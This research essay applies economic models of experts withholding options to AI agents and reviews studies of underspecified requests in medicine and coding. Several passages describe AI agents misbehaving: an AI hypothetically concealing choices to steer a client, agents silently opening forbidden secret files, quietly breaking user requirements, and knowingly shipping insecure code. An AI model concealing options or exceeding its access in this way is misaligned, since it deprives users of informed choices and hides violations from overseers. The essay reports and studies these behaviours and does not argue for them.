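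The investor gets 4 this way, though he would have got 5 if he had known about exchange rates from the start. The 2023 paper uses the term "awareness rent" for what the expert gains by controlling the flow of awareness. She can often increase it by revealing things gradually. Suppose the investor hasn't heard of asset B either, so his best choice is A, which gives him 2 and the broker nothing. If she revealed everything at once, he would move to the contract that gives him 5 and her 1. Instead, she first mentions only asset B. He switches to it, and his standing offer is now worth 2 to her. Then she explains exchange rates, and they agree on the contract that gives him 4 and her 3. Taking two steps instead of one triples her payoff and reduces his by 1.

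Piermont proves that any scheme that reliably gets a self-interested expert to reveal everything is equivalent to a standing offer of this kind. This is a problem for clients who cannot commit themselves, such as a politician drafting a law, who can hardly give a scientific adviser a veto over later drafts. Commercial clients can commit more easily, because an ordinary contract that changes only by mutual consent already works as a standing offer.

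A client who wants the best guaranteed result can propose whatever suits him best at each stage, as if the expert had nothing left to reveal. He doesn't have to guess what the expert might be hiding, which helps because a client can't estimate how likely the expert is to mention an option the client doesn't know about.

The scheme needs the expert to know everything the client knows, which is rarely true of real work. The clinic owner knows how student placements run and which patients share a surname. Piermont illustrates the problem with a small example. The client knows of an option worth 1 to him and 2 to the expert, the expert knows of one worth 2 to the client and 1 to her, and if neither speaks up they both get nothing. If both speak up and the rules select the client's option, he would have done better to keep quiet, because the expert's option would have been the only one available.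 If the rules select the expert's option, she would have done better to keep quiet for the same reason. So no set of rules can always get both people to reveal everything they know and also make efficient use of it.

### Hiding the middle of the range

A standing offer gives the expert a veto, but employers more often let an expert choose from a list of approved options. *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2024) models a client who can approve only the options she knows about and an expert who decides beforehand which options to tell her about. One of the paper's applications is a procurement manager who buys from a list approved by head office.

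Suppose machines come in every grade from 0 to 100, and a job is equally likely to need any of them. The manager wants the exact grade the job needs. Head office cares more about cost and would like a machine 10 grades lower. Each one's loss grows with the square of the distance between the grade bought and the grade they want. The manager first tells head office about as many machines as he likes, and head office then lists the ones he may buy. The manager then learns what the job needs and buys from the list. The grades are invented, but the results below follow from Auster and Pavoni's formulas.

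If head office knew about every machine, it would approve any machine up to grade 80. A manager who wants a higher grade must have a job that needs between 80 and 100. The average such job needs a 90, and for that job head office would prefer an 80.

The manager can get a better list by hiding every machine between about grade 72 and grade 88. When a job needs more than 80, he will now buy an 88 if the list allows it and a 72 if it doesn't. Head office would like an 80 on average, and the two machines are equally far from that, so it has no reason to refuse the 88. In the model, head office sides with the manager when it is indifferent, but he could also make sure of its approval by hiding slightly more below grade 80 than above. Head office therefore approves a machine that it would have rejected had it known about the 80.

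The manager gives up the machines between 72 and 80 to get this, but he still comes out ahead. His average loss falls by about two thirds, while head office's rises by about a tenth. Head office would have no grounds for suspicion, because he has told them about nearly every machine on the market, including the most expensive ones.

If head office already knows about the grade 80 machine, the manager gains nothing by hiding the others, so he reveals them all. Clients can therefore protect themselves without knowing the whole field, as long as they know the option that would mark the limit of what they should allow. But someone new to a field can't tell which option that is.

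Head office would also do better if it were only unsure which machines exist, because it could then approve everything up to some limit, and the manager could buy a 76 if he found one. The trick works because head office hasn't conceived of the machines in the gap and so cannot put them on the list.

### Forbidding instead of permitting

A client could also list what the expert must not do and allow everything else. If she knows all the options, it makes no difference whether she lists what is forbidden or what is allowed. Auster and Pavoni find that if she doesn't know them all, a list of forbidden actions removes any reason for the expert to tell her about new ones. He is already allowed to do anything she hasn't heard of, so telling her could only reduce his freedom.

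Most requests to AI agents are closer to this second kind of list. The clinic owner's request allowed every booking system that had the right logo and fitted the budget. She could not have written the safer kind, because she would have had to name an encryption method and a way to test backups before the agent could use them. An agent limited to what she could name would have had permission to build almost nothing.

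She might instead describe the permitted options indirectly, for example by asking for "whatever a careful developer would do about security". Auster and Pavoni mention indirect descriptions but don't model them, noting that whether one helps or harms the client depends on details she is unaware of. It would probably help a good deal if the agent were capable and well-meaning. But if she asked the procurement manager for "whatever a careful buyer would choose", he would get to decide what a careful buyer is like.

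The client can also let the expert propose something new later. Auster and Pavoni add a clause that lets the manager propose another machine after he has seen the job, and head office can accept or refuse it. Under the conditions they set, this benefits head office on average for any given list, because the manager fills the gap with machines that suit the job better.

But he knows from the start that he can come back, so he may reveal less at first. Suppose the closest machine to grade 80 that head office has heard of is a 60. The manager can conceal everything between 60 and 100 and get the 100 approved along with everything up to 60. Later he asks for a 95. Head office can tell that he prefers the 95 to both the 60 and the 100, so the job must need something between 77.5 and 97.5. Under the old list he would nearly always have bought the 100 for such a job, so the 95 looks like an improvement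 and head office agrees. No one there realizes that he would have asked for an 85 if the job had needed an 85, so his request reveals exactly what the job needs. In this way he can eventually buy any machine he likes.

With these figures, head office gains from the clause only if it already knows of a machine within about 12 grades of the 80. So being able to revise an agreement helps clients who knew roughly the right options at the start, but it can hurt those who knew least.

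### What Italian investors were offered

Some evidence suggests that financial advisers behave like the procurement manager. *Limited Awareness and Financial Intermediation* (Auster and Pavoni, 2022) draws on an online survey of about 1,400 Italian investors about their dealings with banks and advisers between 2007 and 2017. Seventeen questions measured how much each investor knew about financial markets and products. Those who knew less reported that advisers had offered them fewer products, which they saw as more extreme. They also bought investments that were on average riskier, more exotic and harder to sell. These patterns remained when Auster and Pavoni accounted for the investors' wealth, income, education and appetite for risk.

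This matches the model's prediction, but the survey relies on what investors remembered. Someone who knows about bonds is more likely to notice and recall that an adviser mentioned them. Knowledgeable investors may also have asked for more options, in which case the advisers who mentioned fewer weren't hiding anything. The survey can't show which options advisers knew about but left out.

Many investors are unaware of basic options. Auster and Pavoni cite surveys of Italian households from 1995 and 1998 in which almost 95% of respondents had heard of checking accounts, but only 65% of potential investors had heard of stocks and about half had heard of mutual funds.

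In Auster and Pavoni's model, advisers reveal more products when they expect a rival, because an investor who sees two advisers chooses the one who mentions more. When competition is moderate, some advisers reveal everything while others still hide a large part of the product range. Auster and Pavoni also suggest that a regulator could achieve a lot by making investors aware of a single well-chosen product, since advisers would then gain less from hiding the products near it in the range.

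Lei and Zhao (2021) adapted the model to investors who know all the projects but are unaware of some of the events that could affect those projects. According to Francetich and Schipper's summary, the expert reveals only some of these events, and clients who are unaware of more of them give the expert more discretion, in the form of a larger set of projects to choose from.

### Would an AI have a reason to hide anything?

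The experts in these models keep quiet because their goals differ from their clients'. If the broker's payoffs were the same as the investor's, she would explain exchange rates at once and both would get 5. The procurement manager conceals a band of machines about 17 grades wide when he and head office differ by 10 grades. If they differed by 1 grade, the band would be less than 2 grades wide, and if they agreed, he would conceal nothing. The extra loss to head office shrinks even faster than the band. By Auster and Pavoni's formulas, it is proportional to the cube of the disagreement, so a tenth of the disagreement causes a thousandth of the extra loss.

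This is encouraging for anyone who hopes a roughly aligned AI will be good enough, but it depends on the smooth scale of grades, where a small disagreement leads the manager to buy a machine that is only slightly too good. The clinic's notes, however, are either encrypted or not, so even if the convenience-minded AI only slightly preferred to leave them unencrypted, the owner would still lose all 40 points.

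Whether that AI has a motive to hide the choice depends on what kind of preference it has. If it cares which system the clinic ends up with, it is in the broker's position, because an owner who understood the choices would ask for encryption and limits on who reads the notes, and the AI wants neither. It could safely tell her about the backup tests and the old records, since she would agree with it about those, and she would come away thinking it had been very open with her.

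Alternatively, its preference may only be a default for when she hasn't specified something, and it may willingly encrypt the notes if she asks. Such an AI has nothing to gain from silence, but it may still say nothing because she didn't ask, or because it took her short request as a sign that she wanted a short answer. None of the models above covers this case, because they assume that disclosure takes no time or effort, so an expert with no motive to hide anything reveals everything. A real agent makes hundreds of choices in building a booking system, and an owner who had to hear about all of them would stop reading. Even an AI that wants exactly what she wants has to decide which choices to tell her about.

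Both AIs stay silent, but the owner needs to treat them differently. Asking "what have I forgotten?" would probably be enough for the one with a habit. The one that cares about the outcome would mention the backups and the old records instead. In theory a standing offer would make it speak, but the owner would have to let it insist on something at least as good, by its own standards, as the unencrypted system it would otherwise have built, and few clinics should agree to that. Developers can also train the AI to have different preferences, which the investor cannot do with the broker.

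Some of the conflict may come from the company behind the AI. A hosting company that offers customers its own website-building agent has the same reasons as a broker not to mention a cheaper rival. Anthropic's constitution ranks the businesses that deploy Claude ahead of end users, so an agent can be loyal to its principals and still have mixed motives towards the user. The law deals with similar conflicts partly by requiring doctors and lawyers to disclose certain things.

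### Disclosure the owner cannot use

In these models, the client also easily understands what the expert reveals. Auster and Pavoni assume that the principal "fully understands the options that are revealed to her". Piermont's investor needs only one explanation of exchange rates before he can value all nine contracts.

The clinic owner would have a harder time. Suppose the agent tells her that it can encrypt the notes with a key that the hosting company holds or with one that only she holds. She now knows both options, but not that holding the only key would protect the notes from a dishonest employee of the hosting company, or that she would lose every note if she lost the key. The agent could explain this, but its explanation could favor one option, and the awareness models don't account for an expert who reveals every option but describes one more favorably.

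An expert in Piermont's model cannot invent options. The broker can pretend to know less than she does but not more, because she can't describe an option she doesn't know. A language model, however, can describe a backup service or a legal duty that doesn't exist, and the owner could not tell it from a real one. Even if she picked a real option, she would need to know whether she had received it. The investor can look up the exchange rate and see which asset he holds, but encryption is a credence quality, which a buyer can't verify even after purchase, so the owner would have to trust the agent again.

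Piermont also assumes that learning of new options doesn't change the value of the old ones, and says that this excludes a client who meets an idea that "upends what he already understands". The clinic's owner could easily meet such an idea. If the agent explained what a leak of patient notes would involve, she might decide that she doesn't want the notes online at all, and ask for a booking page with the notes kept on paper. She would then want none of the sixteen systems that satisfied her original request.

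## What do people leave out when they ask AI for help outside their field?

The clinic owner is a made-up example, and real people might describe what they need much better than she does. Medicine is a good field for testing this, because nearly everyone has symptoms to describe at some point and few people have the training to know which ones matter.

### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants read a scenario as though it were happening to them, chose the care they needed on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command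 R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group judged the level of care about as well as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition.

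The models received each case either directly, in text written by doctors, or from participants who had read that text and described the case in their own words. This comes close to comparing an expert's request with a novice's. In the participants' chats, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition 65.7% of the time, Llama 3 67.0% and Command R+ 73.2%. On average, that is 26 percentage points lower than when the models worked from the doctors' text.

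Bean and colleagues read 30 of the chats closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model, and the other nine never did. All of them had read a scenario listing a person's symptoms, habits and medical history, including some details that didn't matter, and had to decide what to pass on. Several mostly asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited how useful the model's replies could be.

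The models also made mistakes. In one chat, the model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. When two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was correctly told to get emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Participants often left out the right answer even after a model had suggested it. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of chats, but fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included one. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per chat, about a third of them correct, and the conditions participants chose were correct only slightly more often. So participants lost at least as much through the verification gap as through the specification gap. The two gaps are probably connected, because a model given only half the symptoms has to suggest a wider range of conditions,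 which leaves the user with more wrong answers to sort through.

### Have newer models fixed this?

The three models the participants used between August and October 2024 are now old. Later studies have tested newer models, but in different ways. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 45 written cases to 22 ChatGPT models and found no overall improvement from older to newer models. But the cases were prepared in advance, so they don't test what happens when a patient leaves something out.

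Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, wrote four scripts in which a patient starts with a vague message, and in July 2026 ran them on models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. One script begins "leg sore maybe pulled it." The message leaves out that the patient's calf has swollen on one side after a long journey and that the patient uses hormonal contraception, which together make a blood clot a real possibility. Few people would think to mention contraception when asking about a sore leg, and the guess about a pulled muscle makes a clot seem less likely. All three models gave advice for a muscle strain before asking anything about clots.

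Across the four scripts, 9 of the 12 first replies included home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. The models were more careful when the opening message sounded alarming. All three replied to "chest hurt" with emergency warning signs and questions. A short instruction to ask first stopped the premature advice, but even then only one of the three models asked a vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication. That patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection. No real patients took part, so the scripts show how models handle a poor description, but not how often people give one.

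Real people seem to tell an AI more when it interviews them. In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), 13,917 users of the Fitbit app described their symptoms to one of five versions of an assistant built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four drew out more information before settling on a diagnosis. Those four were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led version, judged against the diagnoses that some participants reported getting from their own clinicians. A fixed list of standard medical questions worked about as well as letting the model choose its own.

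Users had therefore left out at least some information that they knew and would give if asked. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, includes a similar case, in which a patient asks how to lower a laboratory value and mentions only later that a clinician had called it "genetic" and said nothing could be done.

But AI still has difficulty interviewing patients well. *Hx2Dx* (2026) tested seven models on documented medical cases. Models that did well when given the complete case lost a substantial share of their accuracy when they had to take the history and choose the tests themselves. They recovered much of it when someone else supplied the right questions.

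### Software that works but is not safe

People who ask for software can easily leave out security, because an insecure program usually seems to work just as well. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, gave coding agents 186 requests for new features in existing open-source software. An AI wrote the requests, which described what each feature should do but did not mention its security risks. The agent that most often produced a working feature, SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, did so in 57.0% of the tasks, but 79.3% of those features were unsafe.

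One of them checked passwords for Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. It worked, but in some cases it replied faster for accounts that existed than for accounts that didn't. Someone testing the login page by hand wouldn't notice the difference, but an attacker could time the replies to find out which usernames were real.

Ordinary software is probably not that bad, because Zhao and colleagues chose features that human programmers had once built insecurely and later had to fix. The missing instruction was also not the only cause. The agents already had a general reminder to think about security, and when the researchers also told the best agent exactly which kind of weakness to avoid, the share of tasks with a safe, working solution rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. Even a person who knew what to ask for would often not have got it from the agents of 2025.

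Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, audited 200 live web applications that Claude Code or Lovable, two popular AI coding tools, had written almost entirely. They found that 91% of the applications had at least one flaw that an attacker could exploit. They rated about two thirds of the 1,186 flaws they found as high or critical in severity.

The researchers attributed 658 of the flaws (55.5%) to security rules that a safe application needs but that the request did not state, such as scrambling passwords before storing them. They inferred this from the code and its history because they did not have the users' conversations with the agents. They also didn't measure how well the users could program, and many professionals use Claude Code. The figure is good evidence that unstated rules get broken, but it doesn't show how many users left the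 rules out because they had never heard of them.

Another 72 flaws arose because the agent left a security step to the user. One application exported its database to backup files, and the user had to keep those files out of the published code. The user published them, including names, email addresses and scrambled passwords. The clinic owner could remember to ask for backups, get backups that load perfectly, and still expose private data in the same way.

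### Does a more expert request help?

Deng and colleagues also tested how the wording of a request affects security. They took 70 of the flaws, restored each application to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to build the same feature. They worded each request five ways, none of which mentioned the security problem, and ran each version three times.

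| Request | Runs in which the flaw came back, out of 210 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Short, as a non-expert might write it | 54 | 25.7% |
| Detailed, with technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |
| Short, plus a request for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Short, plus a request to review the changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Short, plus "ready for production" | 23 | 11.0% |

The agent avoided the flaw in about three quarters of the runs with the short request, but far less often with the detailed one. Deng and colleagues concluded from the agent's logs that technical detail made it follow the instructions more literally and rely less on its own judgement about security. In the worked booking-system example, each AI had a fixed ranking and the request only narrowed its options. Here the wording seems to have changed the ranking as well.

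The researchers wrote all five versions themselves, so the results do not show that experts write worse requests. The detailed version is their idea of a professional's prompt, but with the crucial requirement left out. A security engineer would probably have included it. The more realistic danger is that a user copies technical instructions without understanding them, which Deng and colleagues advise against.

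The most useful addition takes almost no expertise. Anyone about to put an application online knows that real people will use it but, like the art historian with his paper photographs, may not realise that this is worth mentioning. The clinic owner might not think of the phrase "ready for production", but she could easily write "patients will start using this on Monday". Whether that would work as well is untested here.

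Experts may also get more out of the same result. Across the whole experiment, 434 runs produced code with a flaw. In 90 of them, the agent recognised the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment in the code. A programmer might read the comment and fix the problem, but the clinic owner would be unlikely to open the file.

None of these studies compared what experts and novices leave out when they write their own requests for the same task. The Oxford trial compares laypeople's messages with a text that doctors wrote to be a complete case, which is more than a doctor in a hurry would type. Medical knowledge also might not have closed the whole gap. Bean and colleagues cite earlier research in which physicians with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than physicians without one, and both did worse than the model alone. Physicians know which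 symptoms matter, so it seems unlikely that poor descriptions of the cases were the main reason they did worse than the model.

### Haste, ignorance and trust

Some omissions have nothing to do with expertise. Participants in the Oxford trial received £2.25 each to think about an illness they didn't have, so they had little reason to type out every symptom. One person appears to have held information back on purpose to check whether the model's suggestions fitted it. Someone who is actually ill has more reason to be thorough, but may be too tired or in too much pain to write much.

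Asking people questions doesn't show whether they left details out from ignorance or haste, because they can answer in either case. A better test would be to pay them for complete descriptions, or give them plenty of time, without telling them what matters. Hurried people should then add the missing symptom, while people who don't know its importance would probably write more about the symptoms they had already mentioned. None of the studies above did this. The Fitbit users had some reason to take care because they were describing their own symptoms, but they may still have been hasty. The software makers may often have been rushing, since for half of the 9,041 applications from which Deng and colleagues drew their sample, the first and last recorded changes were about eight days apart or less.

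Experts leave things out on purpose when they trust the person they are writing to. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, 16 professionals from the researchers' own institution, all experienced AI users, each wrote instructions for a long project twice, once for a human colleague and once for an AI, with 20 minutes for each version. The instructions averaged 175 words for the colleague and 346 words for the AI.

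One designer, who was planning a major renovation of his home, told the AI to consult the city's building and planning departments, the history of the neighbourhood and social media posts by people who had been through a renovation. He would have kept only the first two paragraphs of his prompt if he had been writing to a human. "I hired them because they know where to go", he said, adding that he shouldn't hire anyone who didn't know to go to the planning department.

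He is not a builder, so like the clinic owner, he was asking for help outside his field. He did not need to tell a human expert much, because the expert's knowledge had already been tested during hiring. With the AI, he tried to supply that knowledge himself but could only list the offices and sources he had heard of.

Knowing a field well can also make people expect others to fill in what they leave out. A software engineer in the same study worried that an AI told to "use a database" would choose a powerful one that was very hard to run. He expected a human colleague to see, without being told, that the project needed something easy to maintain. The participants said their instructions felt complete, but nobody carried out the projects, so there is no way to know what they forgot.

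People have no comparable hiring process for AI agents, and the agents do little to make up for it. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people who were new to agents use them to plan a holiday, make slides or decide how to spend $2,000 on their own development. The tasks were familiar and people generally completed them, but one recurring problem was that the agents acted as if users already trusted them, without establishing that they deserved it.

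The professionals wrote long instructions for the AI because they did not trust its judgement. As agents improve, people will probably treat them more like colleagues they have hired, and write shorter instructions. That would be reasonable where the agent has become more reliable. But a shorter request also leaves more value judgements to the agent, such as how long a clinic should keep its old notes, and the owner can infer little about how the agent will make those judgements from its record of competent work.

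## What do AI agents do when a requirement is missing?

When a request leaves something open, an AI agent can ask about it, decide and say so, or decide silently. If the agent asks or reports what it assumed, the clinic owner at least learns that there was something to decide. Otherwise, she gets a booking system that looks finished and has no reason to check further. Researchers have measured how often agents do each of these, and whether different models make different choices when a requirement is missing.

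### Finished tasks and broken rules

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 48 practical tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or transcribing audio, each in seven versions. The full version gives the goal, the context (which files and sources to use) and the constraints (what the agent may not open or do). Each of the other six makes one of these vague or leaves it out. The researchers tested five models, two from DeepSeek, two from OpenAI and GLM-5.3, in each of four agent programs, the software that passes a model its instructions and carries out the model's actions. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

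In every version, the researchers scored whether the agent finished the original task and whether it kept the rules in the full request, including rules it had never seen.

| Version of the request | Finished the task | Kept the rules | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | – |
| Goal vague | 25.9% | 94.3% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 31.8% |
| Context vague | 30.4% | 91.7% | 11.7% |
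| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 15.6% |
| Constraints vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 4.9% |

The agents usually failed to finish when the goal or the context was unclear. Unclear context also made them read and write about 60% more text than the full request did, probably because they were searching for the right sources. When the constraints were unclear, completion was only 2.1 percentage points lower than with the full request, averaged over the vague and missing versions, but compliance was 73.0 points lower. When the constraints were missing, the agents finished slightly more tasks than with the full request, but they broke a rule in every run they finished.

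A principal who saw only the finished work would not have noticed that an agent had broken the access rules. In one task, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a report on a website's access logs twelve times in two agent programs, six times from the full request and six times with vague constraints. All twelve files were byte-for-byte identical, yet five of the runs had broken the access rules, in some cases by opening internal records and a file of security secrets. Huang and colleagues don't report whether the agents mentioned this in their closing messages, so the example shows only that nobody could have detected the violations from the report, not that the agents concealed them. Similarly, if an agent read every patient's notes while moving the clinic owner's old appointments into the new calendar, she couldn't tell from the calendar, because the appointments would be in the right place either way.

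The 4.7% figure doesn't show how often agents break an unstated rule when nothing encourages them to. The full request for the scheduling task forbids opening protected profiles and validation packets, and the descriptions of the tools that open them warn that they expose private data and are not needed. The version with missing constraints removes both the prohibition and the warnings, and it tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". The researchers' instructions for writing these versions allowed such nudges. A careful human assistant would probably have opened the files too. The vague version is somewhat fairer because it still forbids retrieving anything clearly secret, though its tool descriptions present the forbidden files as part of the submission process. Agents kept the rules in 46.6% of runs with the vague version.

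### What prompts an agent to ask

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average result that the same model and program had achieved with the full request. This raised the share of runs that finished the task within the rules from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals were missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when constraints were missing. Across both constraint versions, compliance rose from about 26% to 30%, so most violations remained.

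When agents asked about a task with missing constraints, the substituted results were successful 64.8% of the time, but the agents asked in only about 140 of the 2,880 runs. An agent can finish a task without knowing about a rule, but not without knowing what it is supposed to produce.

Even this estimate is probably generous. It assumes that any question reveals every missing requirement, but an agent that asks which time zone to use won't learn from the answer that a file is off limits. It also leaves out any rules the agent broke before it asked. And it assumes that the principal knows the answers, which the clinic owner often would not.

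*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at what makes agents ask. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 tasks in running software systems, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a service, each worded in 32 ways. The wordings differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they name its target and how far a mistake would spread. The paper tests five combinations of model and program with all confirmation steps switched off. When the agents acted, they hit a wrong target or did more than the task needed 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the combination. They often didn't act at all, so these errors occurred in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs.

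Agents asked more often when a phrase such as "the old one" could refer to several things, but they still guessed a lot. With the vaguest targets, only 8.6% of the runs in which they acted were safe and correct, compared with 67.9% when the request named the target exactly. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread through a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). Ji and colleagues suggest that an ambiguous target gives the agent a list of candidates to ask about, while the risk of damage doesn't point to any particular missing fact.

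The stakes are high for the clinic's backups, but the owner's request doesn't mention them, so it contains no ambiguous phrase that would lead the agent to ask about them. Two of the three models in UnderSpecBench were small and cheap. Stronger models may pay more attention to danger, but they would still have to think of the backups themselves.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, deleted information from tasks in three existing benchmarks to make 285 incomplete requests, and gave the agents a simulated user who knew what was missing and answered their questions. On one set of 100 tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 completed every task in at least one of three attempts when given the full request. Given the incomplete versions, it completed 47% without asking and 78% when it could ask. All but one of the models in the study recovered only part of the performance they had lost, even when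 they could ask the user.

The LHAW benchmark also excludes the kind of omission that matters most to the clinic owner. If a request to find all users aged 18 to 34 loses the ages, it becomes a request to find all users, which an agent can still carry out. Pu and colleagues classify such cases as new tasks and discard them. All the owner's omissions are of this kind, because a request for a booking system makes sense without any mention of encryption. The benchmark's results therefore show how agents handle omissions that hinder them, and agents would probably do worse on omissions that don't.

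Agents also ask fewer questions when they are told the user is busy. On the same tool-use tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 runs when its instructions described a user waiting to answer, and 124 when they described a busy executive. An owner who mentions that she has patients all day may therefore get fewer questions.

### Which agents say what they assumed?

An agent that doesn't ask can still report its assumptions. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang et al., 2026) compared 18 models on 86 everyday tasks, and each model did each task three times. A simulated user answered the agents' questions and reacted to their work. An AI judge labelled the 4,644 records on 23 aspects of behaviour, such as when the agent asked questions and what it did about missing information. The judge agreed with the human majority in 83.5% of cases on a sample that people had also labelled.

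Most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions when information was missing, while Qwen's and Google's models more often filled the gap without asking or saying so. When a user's requirements conflicted, GPT and Claude models generally explained the conflict and offered a workable alternative. Qwen's models, and especially Google's, more often changed or broke a requirement without making this clear. Some of the smaller GPT and Claude models were exceptions. Song and colleagues give the example of a traveller who relies on public transport and books accommodation based on a travel plan, then discovers that the plan assumes a car.

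Some agents often go ahead without telling anyone what they assumed, but others usually don't. However, an agent can only report an assumption that it recognises as one. A model that always mentions its guess about a travel budget may still build a website without mentioning that it never considered backups.

These habits are fairly stable from task to task. Song and colleagues profiled each model on half the tasks, then looked for the closest match among profiles built from the other half. The match was the right model 90% of the time and the right model family every time. Yet when the models answered a questionnaire about their own behaviour, they correctly identified their most common behaviour on only about half of the 23 aspects, when random answers would have been right on a third. The clinic owner therefore can't rely on an agent's own account of how it handles gaps.

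The habits can also be hard to change with instructions. The researchers told two of Google's Gemma models to adopt whichever behaviour they showed least. In the larger model, heavy use of decorative symbols rose from 16.5% of runs to 98.4%, but its rarest way of handling missing information rose only from 1.6% to 11.6%. In the smaller model, that behaviour didn't increase. Training the smaller model on records of Claude Opus 5 at work barely made its overall behaviour more like Claude's. Both Gemma models are fairly small, so these results may not apply to the leading models.

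All 18 models ran with the same instructions and the same four tools, one of which was for asking the user questions. The same model can behave very differently in a different agent program. On AM-Bench's incomplete tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked questions in 47.3% of runs in a program called NullClaw but in only 3.0% in another, OpenClaw. In UnderSpecBench, a small OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own program, Codex, but in only 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a tool for it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 reported failures, similarly concludes that what people can see, stop or undo depends on how an agent is set up as well as on its model.

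How often an agent asks questions also depends on the type of work. In the LHAW experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked at least one question in 73% of runs on tool-use tasks but only 11% on coding tasks. GPT-5.2 did so in 97% and 81%, and Gemini 3 Flash in 50% and 0%. Someone who had seen Sonnet ask questions about a spreadsheet would be wrong to expect it to ask as often when writing a program.

Even identical runs can end differently. AM-Bench ran each of its 960 combinations of task, model and program three times. When the constraints were vague, the agent kept the rules in all three runs for 37% of the combinations, broke them in all three for 44%, and had mixed results for 19%. This is more consistent than coin tosses would be, though some of the consistency must come from the tasks, since some rules are easy for every model to guess.

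### What agents choose when the choice is theirs

Models that differ in how they handle a missing requirement may still make the same choice when they fill it in. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave two Anthropic and two OpenAI models programming tasks that each allowed two equally good solutions. For example, a web service can send an ID as a number or as text. When there was no earlier code to copy, all four models favoured the same option in each of the six choices tested.

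The agents also switched options easily. When the researchers filled the project with code that used the other option and told the agents to follow the existing conventions, they switched in 359 of 360 runs. The code closest to their task influenced them most. In one comparison, they switched 96% of the time when three example files came from the part of the project they were extending, but 4% of the time when the three came from a neighbouring part. In some cases, moving the same number of examples to different files changed the switching rate from 0% to 100%.

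*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that agents also followed convention in real projects, where their choices of ready-made code closely matched what was customary in each programming language.

The choice of commercial tools matters more to a client, who may pay for them for years. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* (2026) analyses 810 answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to requests such as "add caching" that named no tool. Amplifying sells this kind of benchmark to toolmakers. Fable chose Stripe all 21 times it picked a payment service. But in 21.4% of its choices it used no outside tool and wrote the feature itself, compared with 20.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, another recent model, and 11% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fable and Opus agreed on whether to use an outside tool 95% of the time, and on the exact tool 80% of the time.

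For logins, Fable wrote its own code in 64% of cases. In one run, it explained that an outside service needed an account and keys "only you can create", so it had built a login that worked in the browser and could later be replaced by the service. This is a reasonable stopgap for the empty practice projects in the study. On a clinic's website, a login check that ran only in the visitor's browser would not stop a determined stranger from reading the notes. The agent disclosed what it had done, but the clinic owner might not understand that her login was a placeholder.

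Models from different companies seem to agree less than models from the same company. In an earlier study by Amplifying, three Claude models had the same top choice of tool in 18 of 20 categories. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor all chose the same tool in only 42% of cases, according to *What AI Coding Agents Pick for Your Stack*, a summary by the software vendor Pinggy of research by a firm named Armature. For an assistant that talks to callers, for example, Claude Code chose Twilio, Cursor chose Vapi and Codex chose OpenAI's own service.

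### Do models favour their makers' products?

One such choice doesn't prove favoritism, since OpenAI's service might be a good one. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models whose makers or close partners sell services for programmers, using 20 programming jobs that services from several companies could do. It measured how much more often each model chose its maker's or partner's service than three models with no tie to any of the companies did. This comparison cancels out any popularity a service has with all models.

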